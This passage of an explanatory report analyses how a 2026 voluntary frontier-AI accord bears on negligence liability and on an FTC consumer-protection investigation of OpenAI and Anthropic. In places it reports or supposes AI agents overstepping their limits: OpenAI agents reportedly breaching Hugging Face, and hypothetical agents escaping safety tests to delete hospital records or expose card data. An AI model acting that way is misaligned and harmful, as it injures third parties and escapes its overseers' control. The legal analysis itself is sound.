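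Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Support for binding rules therefore does not follow party lines exactly, even though Trump, who leads the Republican Party, opposes such rules.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Warner would have to reintroduce his. It would have a better chance, because the majority party's leaders decide what the Senate debates, and a single objection cannot stop a bill if they are willing to spend several days on it. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives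 if everyone votes. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature.

The most likely bargain is the one in the September draft. Trump and many companies want a single national standard to replace state laws, and supporters of regulation want mandatory testing, so each side has something to trade, but the terms would be hard to settle. Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress, published by Politico in October, that would also override some state laws but would let the government block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

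Congress is more likely to hold hearings than to pass a new law. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to prompt both hearings and subpoenas. A committee can demand documents without the president's signature. It could ask the administration for the unpublished August framework and the six companies for any findings from their new auditors.

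## Whether the accord raises the care that negligence law expects of AI developers

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so people harmed by one must rely mostly on older law. Trump's advisers see that older law as a reason not to regulate. Two weeks before the accord, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law on harm from defective products. He argued that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). But the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful in advance if it expects to lose in court, and the accord could make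 losing more likely by showing what a careful company does.

The companies do not seem to have had negligence law in mind. Detailed accounts of the accord's one page of terms, such as Mascellino's, report no mention of negligence, reasonable care or liability.

Most commentators also treated the accord as lacking liability. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded to the accord by calling for "robust legal liability" and regulation (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball discusses lawsuits alongside the accord but does not claim that it changes the law. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came closest to that claim when he described the accord as a path toward "a self-regulation standard" (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an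 Innovative Solution*). But he was writing about how to govern AI, not about what a jury should expect of a developer.

The argument that the accord raises the standard of care is therefore a fairly good inference from general negligence law, though it supports only a modest conclusion. The accord would give an injured person useful evidence but probably no new right to sue.

### The four elements of negligence

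Negligence is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so the details vary. Suppose a signatory's AI agent escapes from a test, gets into a hospital's computers and deletes the records of patients' allergies. A doctor then gives a patient a drug that she is allergic to, and she is badly hurt. To win damages from the AI company, she has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the company had a legal obligation to take care not to harm people like her. Courts usually find one when a company's own conduct creates a risk of physical injury.
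2. Breach: the company took less than reasonable care.
3. Causation: she would not have been hurt if the company had been careful, and her injury is the kind of harm that made its conduct risky.
4. Damage: she suffered a loss for which the law allows compensation. Physical injury always qualifies.

Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the circumstances. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the judgment of an ordinary prudent person. Likewise, an AI company cannot defend itself just by proving that its engineers sincerely thought a model was safe. But a company that takes reasonable care is not negligent, even if an accident happens.

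The accord matters mainly to breach, because a jury needs some idea of what a careful AI developer does.

### Industry custom and The T.J. Hooper

If most companies in an industry take a precaution, a jury may treat a company's failure to take it as evidence of negligence. The accord could help prove that external audits and internal control teams are customary, but promises don't establish a custom until companies act on them. If all six signatories have working audits by the middle of 2027, a developer without one will look careless. This could affect Microsoft and Amazon too, although they never signed, because a custom can count against any company in the industry.

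Other evidence of a custom is accumulating. Five of the accord's six signatories promised outside testing in 2023, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and that the governor planned to sign it. California passed a law on audit standards in September, according to The News International.

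A signatory that has kept all its promises will want to argue in its defense that it did what the whole industry considers careful. The leading case against this defense is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug companies supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, still held the tugs' owners liable, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device.

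By the same reasoning, if all six signatories tested their models for biological risk with the same 20 questions, a jury could still find that all six had been careless. Following the accord would help a company's defense but not guarantee its success.

### Promises as voluntary undertakings

People usually have no legal duty to protect a stranger from a danger that someone else created, but a person who starts to help may have to do it carefully. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once sailors relied on the light, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

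The Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, turns this idea into a rule. Under section 324A of its second edition, someone who undertakes a service for another person, and should know that it protects third parties, can be liable to them for physical harm caused by carelessness. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over another person's duty to the victim, or that someone relied on the service.

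This rule is hard to apply to the accord. A developer that monitors its own models is not obviously performing a service for anyone else, and courts disagree about whether a bare promise counts as an undertaking. Reliance is also hard to prove. A patient who never heard of the accord did not rely on it, even though its stated aim of giving the public confidence sounds like an invitation to do so. Her claim would be stronger if the hospital had connected its systems to the company's model because of the promised audits.

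The external auditors fit the rule better than the developers do, because an auditor performs a service for a developer that is meant to protect other people. If the auditor carelessly approved controls that did not work, and the hospital relied on that approval, the patient might have a claim against the auditor as well.

The companies' plan to write safety standards together carries a similar risk. *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) concerned a man who contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association's standards did not require blood banks to use an available indirect test. New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed a duty of care to people who received blood, even though its members collected it. A court that followed *Snyder* could let victims sue over a careless AI standard, though courts in other states have been more reluctant to hold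 standard-setters liable.

### Proof that a precaution was feasible

Defendants in negligence cases often argue that a precaution was impractical. A signatory would have trouble arguing this about external audits, because it publicly promised one and agreed to a date. It would also find it hard to repeat in court Trump's remark that outsiders would struggle to get into the models.

The accord is less useful to plaintiffs for accidents that happened before September 29. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a class action over the breach is in a California state court. California's evidence code bars plaintiffs from proving a company's negligence with precautions it took after the accident, because lawmakers did not want to punish companies for becoming more careful. The rule does not protect a signatory that has a similar accident in 2027, because it will have made its promise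 before the accident.

The reports that the accord requires may help victims more than its promises do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because design, training and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies. In a lawsuit, the patient's lawyers could demand everything the board committee received. If the committee learned in March that an agent could escape from its test environment, and the agent did so in June, the company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

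Companies may try to keep audit reports confidential by having their lawyers commission the audits. This can protect communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders, according to The News International. Officials would then have a copy of the reports before anyone sued.

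### Why a breach is not negligence per se

A plaintiff can sometimes prove negligence without showing what reasonable care required. If the defendant broke a safety statute without a good excuse, many courts treat the violation as negligence per se, or negligence in itself. The statute must be meant to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man drove a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required, and collided with a car. New York's highest court held that the jury could not treat the missing lights as acceptable.

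The accord cannot raise the care that negligence law expects of AI developers, because neither Congress nor an agency acting under a statute adopted it. If a signatory has no auditor on January 1, 2027, lawyers for a patient suing the company can tell the jury so, but the jury may still decide that the company was careful enough. That could change if Congress wrote the promises into law. A broken promise might also count as deception under consumer law, whether or not the company took reasonable care.

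### Learned Hand's test applied to an audit

Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand proposed a test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). In *Carroll Towing*, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice that it was leaking. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours.

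Suppose an external audit costs $2 million and would remove a 0.5% chance of an accident that causes $1 billion in harm. The expected loss is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million. Since the audit costs less, a company that skips it fails the test. The loss includes harm to everyone, not just to the company and its customers.

The 0.5% figure combines two separate guesses, one about how likely the accident is and one about how often an audit would prevent it. The table shows how the result depends on both.

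| Chance of the accident without an audit | Share of such accidents an audit would prevent | Chance the audit removes | Expected loss avoided | Is it negligent to skip the $2 million audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.5% | $5 million | Yes |
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | $1 million | No |
| 0.4% | 25% | 0.1% | $1 million | No |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | $5 million | Yes |

The audit is worth its $2 million price only if it removes more than a 0.2% chance of the $1 billion accident. Nobody can measure the risk from a new model that precisely. Suppose developers had released 20 comparable models without a billion-dollar accident. The chance of that would be 67% if the true risk were 2% per model and 92% if it were 0.4%, so the record would be consistent with either estimate. The next model might also be more dangerous than any of the 20. Audits of frontier models are so new that there is little evidence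 of how many accidents they prevent.

The burden is uncertain too. If the audit delayed a release by a week and cost the company $10 million in sales, B would rise to $12 million, and skipping the audit would not be negligent under the test, even on the assumptions in the first row.

In court, each side would hire an expert whose estimate, above or below 0.2%, supported its case. Juries rarely hear Hand's formula, and judges usually ask them what a reasonable company would have done. A jury that cannot settle the numbers could give significant weight to a signatory's promise, because it suggests that the company itself thought an audit was worth the price. The company could reply that it signed to please the president, but even if true, that explanation would not make a good impression on a jury.

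### The case against much legal effect

The accord is so vague about audits and controls that a company could often deny breaking it, and a judge would have trouble deriving a standard of care from the word "robust". The minimum internal standards that Stan lists among the January deadlines will help plaintiffs somewhat, since they could compare a company's conduct with its own written rules.

Some courts limit that comparison. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman injured when another theatergoer fell on her in the dark cited the opera house's own policy on ushers with flashlights. New York's highest court rejected her claim, holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. An AI company could likewise argue that its audits went beyond what reasonable care requires.

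Causation is a bigger obstacle. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented her injury. In the first row of the table, an audit prevents only 25% of accidents. The company is negligent to skip it, because even a small reduction in the chance of a billion-dollar loss is worth $2 million. But the patient would still lose if the missing audit were her whole case, because there is a 75% chance the accident would have happened anyway. She would do better to identify a specific failure, such as a network connection that the engineers should have closed. Some states allow patients damages for a lost chance of recovery, but mostly in cases against doctors.

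Strict liability would avoid this problem because the victim would only have to show that the model caused the harm, not that a more careful company would have prevented it. The Future of Life Institute wants frontier AI to fall under the rules for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The European Union has chosen a milder version. Constantin reports that its new product liability rules treat standalone software as a product from December 9, 2026. A person injured by new software in the EU will have to prove that it was defective, but not that the developer was careless, so the accord will matter less in European courts.

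Many victims of AI accidents will also lose only money. American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning financial harm without injury to the plaintiff's body or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence. If an AI agent shut down an online marketplace for a week, the shops that sell through it probably could not recover their lost income in negligence either.

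The Hugging Face plaintiffs rely on a different kind of law, perhaps partly for this reason. According to Duball, they accuse OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The act lets the owner of a computer or data sue for losses caused by unauthorized access.

The last objection is that if every promise becomes evidence, company lawyers will advise executives to promise less. In December, the companies promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting, a promise that is already hard to breach. The administration seems to accept similar reasoning about incident reports. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, reports that the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such limits would not prevent a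 private negligence suit.

*The T.J. Hooper* reduces the incentive problem. A company that promises nothing deprives the plaintiff of one piece of evidence, but it still owes reasonable care, and a jury can still ask why it had no audit when its competitors did.

### Court rulings and state laws in 2025 and 2026

The most informative rulings on the care AI developers owe come from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son after months of conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk generally owes a duty to the people it endangers, and the judge found that the mother had alleged enough to meet that test. The judge also treated the app as a product for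 claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required.

The boy was a user of the product. Courts have said much less about whether developers owe a duty of care to non-users such as the hospital patient, though her physical injury would make that duty easier to establish.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided the same month as *Garcia*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. His claim required him to show at least negligence. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in its position would have done to prevent such errors. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing them. The accord has nothing to do with defamation, but a plaintiff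 in a case about a hacking agent could use it as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done.

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a duty of care, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

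A White House framework for AI legislation recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If Congress adopted this, the victim of a criminal who used a model to plan an attack might have no claim against the model's developer. The change would affect the hospital patient less, since no third party misused the agent that harmed her.

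Few state AI laws give victims their own right to sue over frontier safety. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, required developers to use "reasonable care", but only to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law signed in December 2025, also leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

The 2025 California law that requires incident reports is also the most direct way to give the accord's promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors and their internal governance. If a developer writes its accord commitments into the framework and breaks them, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The money would go to the state, so the patient would still have to prove negligence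 to recover anything herself.

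## The federal consumer-protection investigation of AI companies

The government can act against a misleading safety claim before anyone is hurt, whereas the victim of an AI accident has to prove negligence herself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, does most of this government work. On September 30, 2026, the day after six companies signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their products pose to consumers.

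The timing was partly accidental, because the FTC was responding to a New York Post story. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach went rogue. Neither the breach nor the accord can therefore have prompted it, and the FTC has not explained why it opened the investigation.

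Officials did not name the other companies, so it is unclear whether the investigation covers Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. They did name METR, the nonprofit evaluation group. METR is more likely to be a witness than a target, because the FTC can demand information from almost anyone but has little power to bring consumer-protection cases against genuine nonprofits.

### The demands of October 14

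Two weeks later, on October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are a kind of subpoena. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), citing one unnamed source, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also reports that the agency plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

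OpenAI replied that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". The first reports included no statement from Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

It is unclear how far the investigation had progressed by early December. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the agency could have questioned executives without announcing it. A company's formal objection would probably become public, because the FTC generally publishes petitions to withdraw or narrow its demands.

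### Studies and enforcement investigations

The FTC had asked AI companies for information before, but for different purposes. In January 2024, it began an inquiry into large technology companies' investments in startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). The inquiry ended a year later with a staff report. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test their products' effects on children (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*).

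Both were studies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require written reports from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Companies must answer, and the FTC may use the answers in a later case, but a study usually leads only to a public report.

A civil investigative demand is an enforcement tool that lets the FTC require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The FTC must describe the conduct it is investigating and the law that the conduct may violate. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to order it to do so. OpenAI has now received both kinds of request. The October demand is the more serious, but it is not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

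### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC needs to prove only unfairness or deception, not both, and each has its own test.

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement that courts still use, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

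The agency has already applied this test to AI products. In 2025, it accused Workado, which later settled, of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although tests on general-purpose text found it only 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

Unfairness does not require a false statement. Congress wrote its test into the FTC Act in 1994, and it has three parts:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
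2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

This test fits runaway agents better than the deception test does. Suppose an agent escapes from a safety test, breaks into a photo-sharing service and exposes 300,000 users' card numbers, costing them an average of $20 each. The loss is substantial because small losses to many people are added together, here to $6 million. The users could not have avoided it, since most had never dealt with the developer. If the developer could have closed the network connection for $200,000 without making the safety test less useful, leaving it open brought consumers no benefit worth $6 million.

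In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel chain for weak data security after criminals stole its guests' card details. The AI developer in the example would find it even harder to blame someone else, because its own agent broke in. A breach that damaged only one company's servers would be harder to challenge under the unfairness test, because the FTC would have to show that it harmed consumers too.

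### A claim about audits that never took place

Suppose a company's sales page promises that "independent auditors check every model we release", but no auditor has ever checked one. To prove deception, the FTC would have to establish three facts.

The FTC must show that the company made the claim to consumers, which a saved copy of the sales page would prove. Its case would be much weaker if the company had made the claim only in a private letter to a senator.

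The claim must be likely to mislead reasonable customers. They would take the sentence to mean that someone outside the company had examined the models. The FTC could demand the auditor's contract, invoices and reports. A company that had none would have almost no defense on this point. The October demands cover safeguards and marketing, so the agency can compare what OpenAI and Anthropic did with what they told customers.

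The claim must also be material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies rarely pay to advertise facts that buyers don't care about. The company could try to rebut this by showing that its customers choose a model only for its price and abilities. But if it had signed the accord, it would have endorsed a document that presents audits as a way to give customers confidence.

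The FTC would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. Even if the model was safe, the company would have misled customers about who had checked it.

The agency has won settlements over similar claims. In 2020, it accused SkyMed, which sells emergency travel plans, of displaying a seal that suggested compliance with a health privacy law, although no outside body had reviewed its practices. Auditors can face such charges too. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, told the public that it rechecked them every year, but the FTC found more than 1,000 cases in which it had not. TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000.

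Deception is harder to prove if a company only breaks its promise in the accord. The signatories promised future audits, and a later failure to carry them out does not make the original promise false. The FTC would have a stronger case if it showed that the company never intended to hire an auditor, or kept advertising the promise after abandoning it. The agency has often treated broken privacy promises as deceptive on similar grounds.

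Deception is even harder to prove when an audit took place but was poor. If an auditor spent one afternoon on each model, the claim "independent auditors check every model" would be literally true, so the FTC would need evidence, perhaps from a customer survey, that people understood it to mean something more thorough.

A company can most easily avoid a deception case by saying nothing about audits, because Section 5 does not require them.

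### What the FTC could obtain

ABC News noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). However, a company rarely owes a penalty for a first deceptive claim.

| Remedy | When the FTC can get it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop the practice | After a settlement or a hearing within the agency | The order must be specific enough to enforce |
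| Injunction | From a federal court, if a company is breaking the law or about to | Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC cannot use this route to get consumers' money back |
| Refunds | From a court, if the company broke an FTC rule, or after a final order against plainly dishonest conduct | The second route can take years |
| Civil penalties | Mostly when a company breaks an existing order or certain FTC rules | The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025 |
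| Deletion of models | In settlements with companies that built models from data they obtained deceptively | A false audit claim alone would give little reason for it |

A first order matters mainly because it makes later violations expensive. Facebook, now Meta, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI company that settled over a false audit claim would likewise face penalties if it made another while its order was in force, which is commonly 20 years.

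The need for a specific order could be a serious obstacle in an unfairness case. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data-security program, because the FTC had not specified what the laboratory had to do. An order to keep AI agents "reasonably contained" would be open to the same objection. The agency would have to write concrete requirements, such as a ban on live internet connections during certain tests, and would need technical staff who knew which ones would work.

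### Whether existing law is enough

People who oppose new AI regulation can cite the investigation as evidence that the government already has the power it needs. The FTC started it without waiting for Congress and can compel companies to provide answers they might not volunteer. States have similar powers. On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

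These cases support only part of that argument. Consumer-protection law works well against false claims, and its unfairness test also covers some careless conduct. But the FTC cannot require a company to get its approval before releasing a model. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. To stop a release, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that the release would probably break the law, and it might not learn of the danger in time.

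### Whether the investigation contradicts cooperation

*Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (Raw Story, 2026) contrasts the investigation with Trump's praise for the industry's ability to police itself. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) says the investigation could signal a shift from the government's hands-off approach.

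The investigation conflicts with the accord less than it appears to, because a government can oppose new rules and still enforce existing ones. The FTC had begun investigating before the companies signed, and Trump had told the UN that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if needed.

The investigation is less consistent with what the administration did in 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden, in case they "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC under Ferguson canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. By the following summer, the agency was investigating the largest AI companies.

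Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which in October told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. This makes cooperation more awkward, because a company that complies may be giving evidence to the official who is investigating it. The Force later advised limiting regulatory liability for companies that report incidents, which would ease the problem, but only if the FTC follows that advice.

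### Whether it is a gesture

The investigation could also be mainly for show. Curi describes it as one of several steps the administration has taken to show "a firm hand" with AI companies. There is some reason to doubt that it will lead to a public case. In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand about data security and false statements by ChatGPT, but it had brought no public case by the time Biden left office.

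Ferguson may have other motives. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. He was giving his personal opinion and named no company, but the week before, Amodei had asked for such an exemption so that rivals could agree to slow down. Ferguson later accused AI firms of frightening Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep out smaller competitors, Walker reports. The two companies that received demands are also the two whose chief executives asked the UN Security Council for stronger international action on AI.

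This looks suspicious, but the FTC opened the investigation before Amodei's request, which is evidence against retaliation as the original motive. The FTC also had good reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic first, because both had disclosed incidents. Meta disclosed incidents too, so sending it a demand would make the choice of targets look more even-handed.

Even as a gesture, a demand of more than 50 pages is expensive for the companies that receive it. Their lawyers may have to search millions of messages, and executives who lie under oath risk prosecution. A complaint or a substantial settlement would show that the FTC meant to enforce the law. Outsiders could infer little from another year of silence, because investigations of this size often take longer than that.
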